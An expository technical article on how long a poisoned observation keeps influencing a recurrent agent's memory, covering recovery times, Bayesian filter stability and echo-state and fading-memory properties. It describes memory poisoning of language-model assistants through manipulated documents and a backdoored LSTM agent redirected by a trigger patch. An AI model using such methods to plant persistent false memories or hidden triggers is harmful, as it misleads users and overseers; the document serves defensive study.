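# How Long a Poisoned Observation Stays in a Recurrent Agent's Memory

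## What it means for a poisoned observation to fade

A recurrent agent is a program that acts in steps and carries a memory from each step to the next. Examples include machine controllers, game-playing programs and language-model assistants that keep notes about their users. Memory lets an agent act on things it can no longer observe, but it also lets a single false input keep influencing the agent after the input is gone. A poisoned observation is an input that somebody manipulates while the agent is running. How long its influence lasts depends on how the agent updates its memory, what the agent observes afterwards, and how close to normal the agent must return to count as recovered.

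### The agent and its memory

At step t the agent receives an input u(t), which contains the new observation and often the agent's own last action as well. A function f, the update rule, combines this input with the previous memory state x(t−1) to give the next one:

x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t))

A second function, the readout, turns the memory state into an output y(t), which determines the action. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained agents of this kind in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. Their readout scores each available action by estimating future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

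The memory state is everything that passes from one step to the next, whether a list of activations inside a network, a cache of stored values or a file of written notes. Two copies of an agent that hold the same memory state and receive the same inputs from then on will therefore do the same things, apart from any deliberate randomness, even if their histories differ.

A plain recurrent network updates its state by the rule x(t) = tanh(W x(t−1) + V u(t) + b). It multiplies the old state x(t−1) and the new input u(t) by matrices of learned weights, W and V, adds the results and a constant b, and uses tanh to squash each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Every step rewrites the whole state, so information survives only if the weights recreate it each time.

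A reservoir, or echo state network, can use the same equation, but its designer draws W and V at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only a linear readout. A common variant keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old state at every step, where α is the "leaking rate"; a smaller α gives a longer memory. In *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025) fed a reservoir of 20 neurons zeros at every step except step 10, when they fed it a single pulse of size 1. The pulse set off a wave of activity across the neurons, which gradually died down.

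The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate store, the cell state c(t), with gates that control what enters and leaves it:

c(t) = F(t) c(t−1) + I(t) n(t)

Here n(t) is the new content that the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. Each cell has a forget gate F(t) and an input gate I(t), which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The cell keeps almost all of its old content when F(t) is near 1 and drops almost all of it when F(t) is near 0. A third gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network. An LSTM's memory state includes both the cell state and this gated output.

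### Poisoning while the agent runs

People use the word "poisoning" for two different problems. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses it only for the training stage, when an attacker corrupts the data or the model itself. It calls altering a finished model's inputs "evasion". People who secure agents tend to use "poisoning" more widely. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, uses "memory and context poisoning" in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) for hostile content that a running agent stores and continues to trust.

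Corrupted training data changes the agent's weights, which stay the same from run to run, so wiping the agent's memory does not undo the damage. A poisoned observation changes only the memory state, and in principle the agent can lose that change through its own later updates or an operator's reset. Backdoors involve both training and run-time input, because the attacker corrupts the training so that a particular input, the trigger, sets off a hidden behaviour at run time.

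A poisoned observation also leaves the environment unchanged, at least at first. In the setup of *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a 2024 paper on such attacks, the attacker alters only what the agent observes, while the environment responds to its true state and the agent's action.

The effect of a poisoned observation on the memory doesn't depend on intent. A failing sensor that reports one absurd temperature disturbs the memory exactly as an attacker would by sending the same number.

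### The clean twin and the recovery time

Contamination is the difference between the agent's run and that of a clean twin, a copy that starts from the same memory state but receives the true observation in place of the poisoned one. Comparing the agent's memory with the truth would not isolate the effect of poisoning, because an agent can be wrong for many other reasons. The twin may also be badly mistaken about its surroundings, but its run still shows what the agent would have remembered and done without the interference.

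Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*. Their LSTM agent crossed a grid full of holes and could see only the squares immediately around it. They ran it twice on the same grid, and in one run a coloured patch appeared in its view at step 12 and vanished at the next step. The agent walked to the top left corner in that run, and to the top right, where its user wanted it, in the run without the patch. The experiment shows that an LSTM can retain the effect of one observation for the rest of a run. An ordinary agent might not react in the same way, because the researchers had trained a backdoor into this one by rewarding it for changing its destination after the patch.

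To put a number on the duration, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, defined a recovery time for LSTMs. Take two input sequences that differ for a while and then agree at every step after step s. Start the same network from the same memory state on both, and call the outputs y(t) and ŷ(t). Choose a tolerance e. In the notation used above, the recovery time is the smallest number of steps k such that

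‖y(t) − ŷ(t)‖ ≤ e for every t ≥ s + k

If no such k exists, the recovery time is infinite.

The words "for every" mean that a run that drifts back to within the tolerance and later leaves it again has not recovered at the first return. They also mean that a finite test cannot establish recovery for all later steps. A test of 1,000 steps may show that the outputs agreed from step 200 to the end, but not that they would have agreed at step 1,001. A finite test also cannot show that the recovery time is infinite.

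Yoshihara and colleagues argue that requiring exact agreement is too strict in practice, given rounding and numerical error, and that the difference only needs to fall below a threshold. Whoever chooses that threshold has to justify it, because a sensible value depends on the application. An error of one centimetre in an estimated water level may be harmless in a reservoir but could make a laboratory instrument useless.

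Their definition compares outputs, but replacing y(t) with x(t) in the formula compares memory states instead, and the two versions can give very different answers. In both versions, each result applies only to one pair of input sequences and one starting state. Different observations after the poisoning could speed up or slow down recovery, so Yoshihara and colleagues also derived an upper limit that holds for all permitted inputs. The definition also assumes that both runs receive identical inputs once the poisoning has stopped, which is often false for an agent whose actions change what it observes next.

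### Four possible outcomes

In the best case, the difference in memory shrinks to zero and so does the difference in behaviour. This happened with the pulse in the 20-neuron reservoir. It also happened in some of the LSTM cells that Yang and colleagues recorded, which jumped when the patch appeared and soon returned to their normal range. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025) point out in *Echoes of the Past* that fading influence is a natural assumption for physical systems with friction or some other form of dissipation. Conditions such as the echo state property concern whether a given network must behave this way. Under that property, each input history permits exactly one sequence of memory states.

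Sometimes the difference stays in memory without changing what the agent does. The readout may not depend on the part of the state that the poisoning altered, or the action scores may shift too little to change which one is highest. Networks can also retain irrelevant information. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to a maze task that drifted at random and had no bearing on the reward, then estimated how much information the agent's memory held about them. Training reduced the amount but did not eliminate it. With four such variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant ones. A false reading of one of these variables could therefore cause a lasting change in the agent's memory without harming its performance.

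The dormant case looks the same from outside at first, because the difference stays in memory without changing the agent's behaviour until a decision depends on it. The T-maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used has this structure even without the added variables. An agent starts at one end of a corridor 50 or 100 steps long, and its first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the far crossroads. The right move is the same in either case until the agent reaches the crossroads. If somebody falsifies the first observation of an agent that has learned the task, the poisoned run and its clean twin take identical actions along the corridor, then turn in opposite directions at the crossroads. An overseer who compared only their actions and stopped after 40 steps would wrongly report a full recovery.

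When a language-model assistant stores a false note in its written memory, the note has no effect on its answers until the assistant retrieves it, so there may be nothing to notice in the meantime. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied false memories about a user that an assistant had stored while reading a manipulated document. They then opened a new conversation without the document, so only the stored memory could carry its influence. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack worked all the way from reading the document to later misbehaviour in 41.0 to 73.9% of the tests of conversational behaviour, depending on the model.

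Finally, the contamination can last and keep affecting behaviour. In the backdoored agent of Yang and colleagues, some cells moved out of their normal range when the patch appeared and stayed out for a long time. When the researchers changed the values of such cells by hand during a run, the agent still avoided the holes but switched from one destination to the other, which is good evidence that these cells held its goal. On some unfamiliar grids, a sequence of harmless observations also pushed a goal cell out of its normal range without the patch, and on others such a sequence pushed the cell back after a real trigger. The comparison agent without a backdoor showed no long-lasting shifts, although Yang and colleagues expected some layouts, such as one that forces a long U-turn, to produce them in clean agents too.

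The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes two ways a poisoned observation can last in written memory. In persistence, the agent keeps retrieving the original poisoned entry. In propagation, the agent writes the poison into new entries or previously harmless ones. Deleting the original entry ends persistence but leaves the poison in any other entries it has spread to.

### The simplest case

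A memory that consists of one number is enough to show how fading works, and how slow it can be. Let the update rule be

x(t) = a x(t−1) + u(t)

with a between 0 and 1. At each step the agent keeps the fraction a of its old memory and adds the new input. Now suppose that one poisoned observation is too large by 1. At that step the poisoned memory exceeds its clean twin by 1. At the next step both runs add the same input, which cancels when one subtracts them, and the difference becomes a. After k steps it is a^k. The true observations that arrive in the meantime make no difference to the speed; in this system they dilute nothing and correct nothing.

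| a | Error left after 100 steps | Steps to halve the error | Steps until it is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | about 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 37% | about 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 90% | about 693 | 4,603 |

The error fades in all three systems, so all three pass any test that checks only whether the influence of an old input eventually disappears. But in a controller that takes ten steps a second, the error would fall below 1% of its original size in less than five seconds in the first case and nearly eight minutes in the last. If the task lasts 500 steps and a = 0.999, about 61% of the error remains at the end. A proof that contamination must die out is therefore of little use to an overseer unless it also gives the rate.

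Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds only a fixed number of steps to the recovery time, about 22, 229 or 2,301 for the three values of a. An initial error ten times as large adds the same number. With a tolerance of zero, the recovery time is infinite in all three cases, because a^k never reaches zero. At a = 1, the memory just adds up its inputs, so the error never shrinks.

In an LSTM, the forget gate corresponds to a. If the gates and the new content were the same in both runs, the difference in a cell after k steps would be the original difference multiplied by k successive values of F(t). The poisoning can also alter the gates, so the match is only approximate. *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) still derives a useful rule from it, which is that a cell has a memory of about T steps when its forget gate is near 1 − 1/T. By this rule, the three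 rows of the table correspond to memories of roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites later work by Ohno and Kumagai, who found that the forget gate still dominates the time scale under more general conditions.

Tallec and Ollivier wanted networks that could learn from events far in the past, and starting the gates at these values greatly improved learning on artificial tasks with delays of hundreds or thousands of steps. But the update rule applies the same factor to a false input as to a true one. In a T-maze with a corridor of 100 steps, a one-number memory with a = 0.9 would retain about 0.00003 of its first observation at the crossroads, which is too little to be useful. With a = 0.99 it would retain 0.37, enough to choose the right turn, but it would also retain 0.37 of a false observation.

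Yoshihara and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the water level in a system of two tanks, adding a penalty that pushes the network towards faster recovery. As they strengthened the penalty, the recovery time tended to fall and the prediction error to rise. Gates reduce this trade-off somewhat, since an LSTM can learn to hold some inputs for a long time and discard others within a few steps. That helps against a poisoned observation that resembles noise, but one that resembles the inputs the network has learned to keep will stay for as long as they do.

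## How long a correct reasoner would be misled

Even a useful memory will hold some contamination, so an overseer needs a baseline for judging how much is too much. A natural choice is an ideal Bayesian agent, which knows how the world changes and how reliable its sensor is, and draws exactly the conclusions that its observations support. A false reading misleads even this agent, because it looks the same as a true one. If a trained network stays contaminated much longer than the ideal agent would in the same situation, its memory has a fault worth looking for. If it recovers much sooner, it is probably discarding true information as well.

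### Belief, prediction and update

The ideal agent's memory state is its belief, which consists of a probability for each possible state of the world. Suppose a household robot tracks whether a person is in the kitchen or the living room. It cannot see the person, but a sensor indicates the right room 80% of the time. Between readings, the person changes rooms with probability 0.1.

The robot revises its belief in two stages. The prediction step allows for movement: if the robot gave the kitchen a probability of 0.8, it now gives it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The Bayes update then takes in the new reading. It multiplies the probability of each room by the chance of getting that reading if the person is there, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After a kitchen reading, the kitchen's probability becomes

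(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.919

Mathematicians call the whole procedure, repeated at every step, a filter.

Suppose the robot begins undecided and the sensor correctly indicates the kitchen, but an attacker changes that one reading to "living room". The clean twin then gives the kitchen a probability of 0.8, and the robot gives it 0.2. From then on, both apply the same calculation to the same readings, so the robot is equivalent to a filter that started from a wrong prior, or initial belief. Mathematicians have studied that problem for decades, and they call a filter stable if beliefs that start from different priors merge as observations arrive.

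In this example, the prediction step brings the two probabilities to 0.74 and 0.26, which reduces the difference between them from 0.6 to 0.48. A true kitchen reading in the same time step then takes them to 0.919 and 0.584, a difference of 0.335. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, distinguish two sources of such recovery. The world may mix, meaning it changes so much that its earlier state stops mattering, or the observations may carry enough information to correct the error.

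### A test for worlds that mix

McDonald and Yüksel built a test from two numbers, one for the world and one for the sensor. A table T describes the world's behaviour, with a row for each present state that lists the probabilities of the next states. The overlap between two rows is the sum of the smaller entry in each column, and the Dobrushin coefficient d(T) is the smallest overlap between any two rows. It is 1 if all rows are the same, so that the present state does not affect the next one, and 0 if some two states have no possible next state in common. A second table Q lists the probabilities of the sensor's readings in each state, and its coefficient d(Q) measures how much the readings from different states overlap.

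The prediction step multiplies the gap between two beliefs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, by at most 1 − d(T), so it never widens the gap. The Bayes update can widen it, even though this is the step at which the agent learns from a reading. McDonald and Yüksel give an example with three states, in which the correct belief is (0.05, 0.65, 0.3) and the wrong one is (0.2, 0.65, 0.15). The gap is 0.3 before the reading and 0.3728 on average after it. Most of the widening comes from a reading that is impossible in the third state and occurs 16% of the time. After this reading, the update moves the third state's probability to the other two states in both beliefs. The correct belief then gives the first state a probability of 0.19 and the wrong belief gives it 0.48, which makes the gap 0.585.

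On average over the readings that the true world would produce, an update multiplies the gap by at most 2 − d(Q). Putting the two stages together, McDonald and Yüksel proved that the expected gap shrinks by a constant factor at every step if

(1 − d(T)) (2 − d(Q)) < 1

If d(T) is above one half, the condition holds for any sensor at all.

The robot's sensor matrix Q has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so d(Q) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The other coefficient depends on how restless the person is.

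| Chance of changing rooms | d(T) | Factor per step | Guaranteed time until the expected gap is below 1% of its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 11 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 × 1.6 = 1.6 | none |

A factor above 1 does not show whether the robot recovers. With a switching probability of 0.1 it does, as we can see by measuring the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the kitchen's probability to the living room's. A kitchen reading adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds, and a living-room reading subtracts the same amount. These shared inputs cancel, as in the one-number memory, so the update leaves the difference in log-odds unchanged. The prediction step multiplies that difference by at most 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so less than 1% of it remains after 21 steps, whatever the readings were. When the switching probability is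 0.3, the factor is 0.4 and six steps are enough, so the general test was too pessimistic there as well.

The test is pessimistic partly because of how it treats good sensors. A perfect sensor has d(Q) = 0, the worst possible score, although a single reading from it would bring both beliefs to the truth. McDonald and Yüksel trace this to a step in their proof that discards the information in the reading. The test relies only on mixing to bring the beliefs together, and requires only that the sensor not interfere too much. An overseer who finds a factor above 1 should therefore look for another argument before concluding that the contamination will last.

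The result also covers agents whose actions affect the state. Using the lowest d(T) over all available actions gives a guarantee that holds however the agent chooses among them. Like the recovery time, this guarantee assumes that both beliefs are updated on the same actions and readings.

### Facts that never change

Suppose the person has fallen asleep and stays in the same room, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. Replacing one kitchen reading with a living-room reading then shifts the log-odds by 2 ln 4 = 2.77, which makes the kitchen's odds 16 times too low. No later reading can reduce that difference in log-odds.

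The robot can still end up believing the truth. If the person really is in the kitchen, each further reading raises the log-odds in both runs by 0.83 on average. Both climb without limit, so the fixed difference between them has less and less effect on the probabilities. Once later kitchen readings outnumber later living-room readings by four, the clean twin gives the kitchen a probability of 0.999 and the robot gives it 0.985. But the robot takes longer to become sure enough to act. If the threshold is 99%, the clean twin needs five more readings on average and the robot needs about eight. A network that stored the log-odds directly would carry a permanent difference in its memory state, but its answers would recover.

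How long a correct reasoner would be misled depends on later evidence, and sometimes there is none. In the T-maze, an ideal reasoner that received a false first observation would reason correctly and still take the wrong turn at the crossroads. However long it took to recover there, the delay would not be a sign of faulty memory. To protect the agent, a designer would have to supply a second, independent indication of where the treasure is.

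### What later observations can correct

van Handel (2007), in *Observability and nonlinear filtering*, calls a model observable if no two initial beliefs lead to the same probabilities for the agent's future observations. He proved that a filter for an observable model is stable, provided the possible states form a bounded range (more precisely, a compact set). With an unbounded range it is less simple, and *Uniform observability of hidden Markov models and filter stability for unstable signals* (2008) works with a stronger condition. For a finite number of states, van Handel found that a somewhat weaker property, detectability, settles the matter. In a detectable model, any difference between beliefs that the observations cannot reveal dies out through the world's own changes.

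*Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) covers worlds like the robot's, which have a finite number of states and move in discrete steps. The filter is stable if the model is observable. If every reading has some chance of occurring in every state, the filter is also stable when the model is detectable or when the world eventually loses all trace of where it started. These results apply to the robot both with a switching probability of 0.1 and with the sleeping person, because over time the share of kitchen readings reveals the room.

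An example that Mehta takes from Kaijser shows what can go wrong without the condition on the sensor. Four states form a ring, and at each step the world either stays where it is or moves on to the next state, with equal probability. The sensor makes no errors, but it indicates only whether the state is odd or even. This world mixes thoroughly, yet the gap between two beliefs never shrinks after the first reading. The readings show every move, so an agent can follow the world around the ring, but they never show which side of the ring it started on. An agent that is wrong about the starting side therefore stays wrong forever. A small amount of noise in the sensor prevents this, because the agent then gradually loses count of the moves, and with it the false belief about the starting point.

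Kaijser's ring also shows that checking a memory through the agent's predictions can miss contamination. A contaminated agent and its clean twin both expect a move with probability one half, so they predict the next reading equally well. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (2014) makes the general point that in a model with a finite number of states, predictions of the next observation recover from a wrong prior whatever the model's other properties, but beliefs about the hidden state may not.

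Observability alone does not limit how long a correct reasoner can be misled. To get a rate of recovery, *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) requires every observation to be informative. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that must act without knowing the full state of the world.) For any two beliefs, the probabilities they imply for the next reading must differ by at least a fraction γ of the gap between the beliefs. The robot's sensor has γ = 0.6. The requirement does not restrict how the state changes, and a better sensor strengthens the guarantee, whereas in the Dobrushin test a better sensor weakens it.

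When the evidence is weak, correction can be very slow. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) constructed a world whose states fall into two equal groups. The state moves at random within its group and never leaves it, and the agent starts undecided about which group the state is in. Half of the readings give no information about the group. The others are like tosses of a slightly biased coin, and the bias shrinks as the number of states grows. With 200 states, the coin favours the correct group by only 52.5% to 47.5%. Dobson and colleagues proved that the number of readings needed to bring the expected gap below ε grows in proportion to S log(1/ε), where S is the number of states. An ideal reasoner would therefore take roughly twice as long to correct itself in a world with twice as many states.

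### Possibilities with zero probability

A Bayes update multiplies probabilities, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes its sensor is perfect. A single false living-room reading then reduces the kitchen's probability to exactly zero. If the person never moves, later kitchen readings cannot raise it. The calculation fails at the first of them, because the robot has to divide by the total probability of a reading it considers impossible, which is also zero. If the person does move, the prediction step restores some probability to the kitchen and the robot can recover.

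For this reason, the theorems on wrong priors need an assumption about what the wrong belief rules out. McDonald and Yüksel require the wrong belief to give nonzero probability to everything that is possible under the correct belief. Mehta requires the two beliefs to rule out exactly the same states. A designer can help to meet either condition by never letting the agent treat a reading as conclusive. With an assumed accuracy of 99.9%, one false reading shifts the log-odds of an unchanging fact by about 13.8, which is large, but a finite amount of genuine evidence can outweigh it.

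### Wrong models and repeated poisoning

So far the agent has had a correct model of its world, but a wrong model can make a passing error permanent. If the person changes rooms with probability 0.1 while the robot assumes that nobody ever moves, the robot adds up its evidence. A single false reading then leaves its log-odds 2.77 away from those of a clean twin with the same wrong model. Over a long run, kitchen and living-room readings are equally common, so the log-odds drift up and down and keep returning to near zero. Each time they do, the twin can be at 0.8 while the robot is at 0.2. These episodes become rarer but never stop. With the right model in the same house, the robot would have lost nearly all of the error in 21 steps.

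Smaller mistakes in the model do limited damage if the filter is forgetful enough. González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, studied agents that have the right model of their sensor but a wrong model of how the world changes. A false reading disturbs the belief once, whereas a wrong model adds a fresh error at every prediction. Let ε be the largest error that one prediction can add, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C be the factor by which prediction and update together shrink an existing gap, taken at the step where they shrink it least. If C is below 1 and the updates do not widen the gap on average, the expected distance from the correct belief is in the long run at most

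ε / (1 − C)

For ε = 0.02 and C = 0.8, the bound is 0.1. If it holds for both the contaminated agent and its clean twin, the two could still differ by up to 0.2, so the result limits the contamination but does not show that it vanishes.

In practice, an agent usually has to learn its model of the sensor from data as well. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, allow for small errors in both models and find that the expected error in the belief stays proportional to them. Their result requires a stricter condition, (1 − d(T)) (4 − 3d(Q)) < 1, which must hold for the lowest coefficients among all the models under consideration. The robot doesn't meet this condition even with a switching probability of 0.3, which gives 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12. The person would have to change rooms with a probability of about 0.32 or more.

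All of these guarantees assume that later readings come from the true world through the true sensor, so they apply only after the last poisoned reading. If the fact never changes and an attacker keeps replacing a randomly chosen fraction f of the readings with the wrong answer, the share of correct readings falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − f). Once f exceeds 0.375, most readings are wrong, and even a robot that reasons ideally becomes increasingly certain of the wrong room if it still trusts its sensor.

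A robot that expects some tampering can trust its sensor less. If it treats the readings as 70% accurate, one swapped reading shifts the log-odds by 1.69 instead of 2.77, but untampered readings also count for less, so the robot learns more slowly. How long a correct reasoner would be misled therefore depends partly on what it assumes about attackers, and the overseer has to state that assumption along with the standard.

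### Remembering only the last few steps

An agent can do without old observations if they hardly affect a correct belief. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, studied policies that use only the observations and actions from a window of the last N steps. When McDonald and Yüksel's condition holds with a factor α, the expected error from resetting the belief at the start of the window is at most 2α^N. Under the same condition, the loss in performance compared with unlimited memory shrinks exponentially as the window grows. For the robot with a switching probability of 0.3, a window of 12 steps keeps the expected error below 0.01.

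*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every run, not just on average. It assumes that each step multiplies the gap between two beliefs by at most 1 − ρ, whatever the action and reading. Two histories that agree on the last l steps then lead to beliefs at most (1 − ρ)^l apart. The robot meets this assumption when the switching probability is 0.3, with 1 − ρ at about 0.44. It does not at 0.1, because a surprising reading can nearly double the gap between two confident beliefs before later steps close it again.

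With a window, the agent can hold a poisoned observation for only a known number of steps. The observation may still influence the agent for somewhat longer through the agent's own actions, which the window also records and which may have changed the world. A window suits only problems in which old observations stop mattering, so one of 12 steps would be useless in the T-maze.

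## Checking whether a network must forget its past

A recurrent network feeds each memory state into the next and, unlike an agent with a window, has no fixed cut-off for old inputs. An overseer therefore has to work out from the update rule whether those inputs must lose their influence. Researchers have defined several properties that capture this idea. *Echoes of the Past*, by Ortega and Rossmannek, puts them in a common language and shows that they differ, although researchers have often treated them as interchangeable.

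### Four forgetting properties

An input history …, u(−2), u(−1), u(0) extends back without end. A solution for this history is a sequence of memory states in which each state follows from the previous one by the update rule, x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t)). A memory state is reachable if it occurs in a solution for some input history.

| Property | Definition | Meaning for contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Echo state property | Every input history has exactly one solution | The inputs alone determine the memory |
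| State forgetting | Start two runs from any two memory states and give them the same inputs; the difference between them goes to zero | Contamination disappears however it got into the memory |
| Input forgetting | The same, but only for reachable memory states | Contamination that came in through the inputs disappears once the inputs agree again |
| Fading memory | The present memory state depends continuously on the input history, and histories count as close when their recent inputs are close | A false input from long ago hardly affects the present memory |

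Input forgetting describes a poisoned observation most directly. Suppose somebody replaces the true observation u(0) with a false one, û(0), and then stops. After n more steps, the two runs have these histories:

clean twin: …, u(−1), u(0), u(1), …, u(n)

poisoned run: …, u(−1), û(0), u(1), …, u(n)

The two histories share their latest n inputs, and each time n increases by one, the input that differs moves one step further into the past. The definition of input forgetting is stated only in terms of memory states, but as Ortega and Rossmannek explain, each reachable state stands for a history that leads to it. The property therefore compares two histories that differ in the past and agree from some point on. They may differ in any number of past inputs, so the property covers a long attack as well as a single false reading.

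The echo state property, by contrast, compares two memory sequences under the same input history, and connecting it with a changed input requires a theorem. State forgetting covers more than a poisoned observation requires. An overseer needs the extra coverage if somebody has edited the memory directly, or if the agent started recently from a state, such as all zeros, that no infinitely long input history would produce.

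These forgetting properties concern whether today's contamination will disappear. Each also has a "shifted" version, which concerns whether contamination from long ago still affects the memory today. The shifted version fixes the inputs up to the present, starts the two runs n steps ago, and requires their present difference to vanish as n grows.

### Which properties imply which

State forgetting implies input forgetting because it is the same condition applied to more memory states. Most of the other implications require compactness. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. A tanh network's memory meets this condition because every entry lies between −1 and 1. An LSTM's cell state has no built-in limit, but if the inputs are bounded, the forget gate can't exceed some value F below 1. Each step adds at most 1, so a cell that starts within ±1/(1 − F) stays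 there.

When the memory states are compact, Ortega and Rossmannek show that the echo state property implies fading memory. It is also equivalent to shifted state forgetting with a time limit that holds for all starting states, though the limit may depend on the inputs. If the permitted input sequences form a compact set too, the echo state property gives a single limit for everything. For each tolerance ε there is then a number of steps N such that

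‖x(n) − x̂(n)‖ ≤ ε for every n ≥ N

for any two runs on the same inputs, whatever those inputs are and wherever the runs started. The forward and shifted versions coincide in this case. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, had stated this equivalence for echo state networks, correcting an earlier version that was too weak.

A gated memory that holds one number shows why the inputs matter. When the gate is open, the memory becomes the average of its old value and the new observation, both between 0 and 1. When the gate is closed, the memory doesn't change. Suppose the gate setting is part of the input and every permitted history contains infinitely many open steps. Given the same inputs, each open step halves the difference between any two starting memories, so the past inputs determine the memory exactly and the echo state property holds. But the gate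 can still close permanently just after a false observation, in which case the error stays forever.

Suppose the gate must also open infinitely often in the future. Every error then fades, but the gate may stay closed for any finite number of steps, so no time limit covers all inputs. If the design forces the gate open at least once in any 100 steps, 700 steps are enough to bring an error below 1% of its original size, because seven halvings leave 0.8%. Compactness rules out the first two situations. A compact set of input sequences that allows closed stretches of every length must include the sequence in which the gate never opens, and the echo state property fails for that sequence because the memory could have held any number all along.

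*Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) describes a linear network that has the echo state property but lacks the strongest form of fading memory, because its inputs have no common size limit. The one-number memory with a = 0.9 behaves the same way. A false reading of 100,000 would still leave an error of 2.7 after 100 steps, and however long the delay, a large enough false reading would leave a significant error. Clipping the inputs to a fixed range removes this problem.

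State forgetting does not imply the echo state property, even when everything is compact. *Echoes of the Past* gives a counterexample in which the memory state is a position on a circle, numbered from 0 to 1 so that 0 and 1 are the same point, and the update rule squares the number. A run that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.81, then 0.66, and on towards 0. Every run approaches this point, so any two runs converge and state forgetting holds. But any position can also be traced back through an endless past by taking square roots, so many memory sequences fit the same input history and the echo state property fails. This rule ignores its inputs, but Ortega and Rossmannek note that one can alter it so that the inputs matter and the other properties still hold.

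The circle has no common time limit either, and a smaller disturbance can take longer to disappear. A run that starts at 0.999 is 0.001 away from the resting point, but it has to travel around the circle to return. It is about 0.4 away after nine steps and takes twelve to get within 0.02. A run that starts at 0.999999 begins closer to the resting point but needs ten more steps to get that close again.

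### Fading memory without the echo state property

Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025) remark in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* that fading memory alone does not imply the echo state property. This fits the definition of fading memory in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, which does not require the echo state property. Under that definition, a history may have several solutions, and fading memory means that the whole set of solutions changes only slightly when the history changes slightly. The remark is harder to reconcile with *Echoes of the Past*, which defines fading memory only for networks that already have the echo state property.

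Ortega and Rossmannek proved that, under this wider definition, a network with fading memory has the same number of solutions for every input history. If one history has exactly one solution, then every history does, and the network has the echo state property. So the remark is correct only for networks in which no history has exactly one solution.

A network can fail the echo state property even though no poisoned observation can do lasting damage. One example is a network whose memory holds two numbers. The first follows x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + u(t), and the second never changes. A false observation fades from the first number and never enters the second. But two copies of the network that start with different second numbers stay different forever, which violates the property.

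If every neuron in an ordinary tanh network receives some input, a strong enough signal pushes all of them close to −1 or 1 and leaves only one solution. According to *Stability and Memory-loss go Hand-in-Hand* (Manjunath, 2020), such a network has fading memory if and only if it is robust to small changes in every possible input, and this robustness requires the echo state property.

Many networks have fading memory at most inputs even when they lack the echo state property. Ortega and Rossmannek proved that if the set of memory states is compact, then under mild conditions the exceptions form a "meager" set, which is negligible in a topological sense. This helps explain why reservoirs often work well without a guarantee, but it protects less against an attacker, who may look for the exceptions. A false observation might also move the agent from one solution to another when a history has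 several, and fading memory doesn't rule that out.

### Why fading memory has no rate

The usual definition of fading memory seems to include a speed. It measures the distance between two histories u and v with weights w(k) that shrink towards zero as the inputs get older:

distance = the largest value of w(k) ‖u(−k) − v(−k)‖ over all k ≥ 0

A network has fading memory with respect to these weights if, for every tolerance ε, there is a δ above zero such that histories less than δ apart lead to memory states less than ε apart. In *Echo state networks are universal*, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018) proved that when the inputs have a common size limit, a network that has fading memory with one set of weights has it with every other, even weights that shrink faster. They conclude that the property contains no information about how quickly a network forgets.

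The one-number memory with a = 0.999 forgets slowly but can still pass a test with fast-shrinking weights. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the tolerance is 0.02, and the weights halve at every step. Inputs more than about 12,200 steps old can together change the memory by at most 0.01, so the total change stays within the tolerance if the more recent inputs agree closely enough. Because the weights shrink so fast, this requires a δ with more than 3,600 zeros after the decimal point. The network still passes, because the definition only requires δ to be positive.

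*Differentiable reservoir computing* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2019) shows that when inputs are bounded, a network with fading memory forgets them within a time limit that is the same for all inputs. But fading memory alone doesn't determine how long that limit is, and it could be ten steps or ten million.

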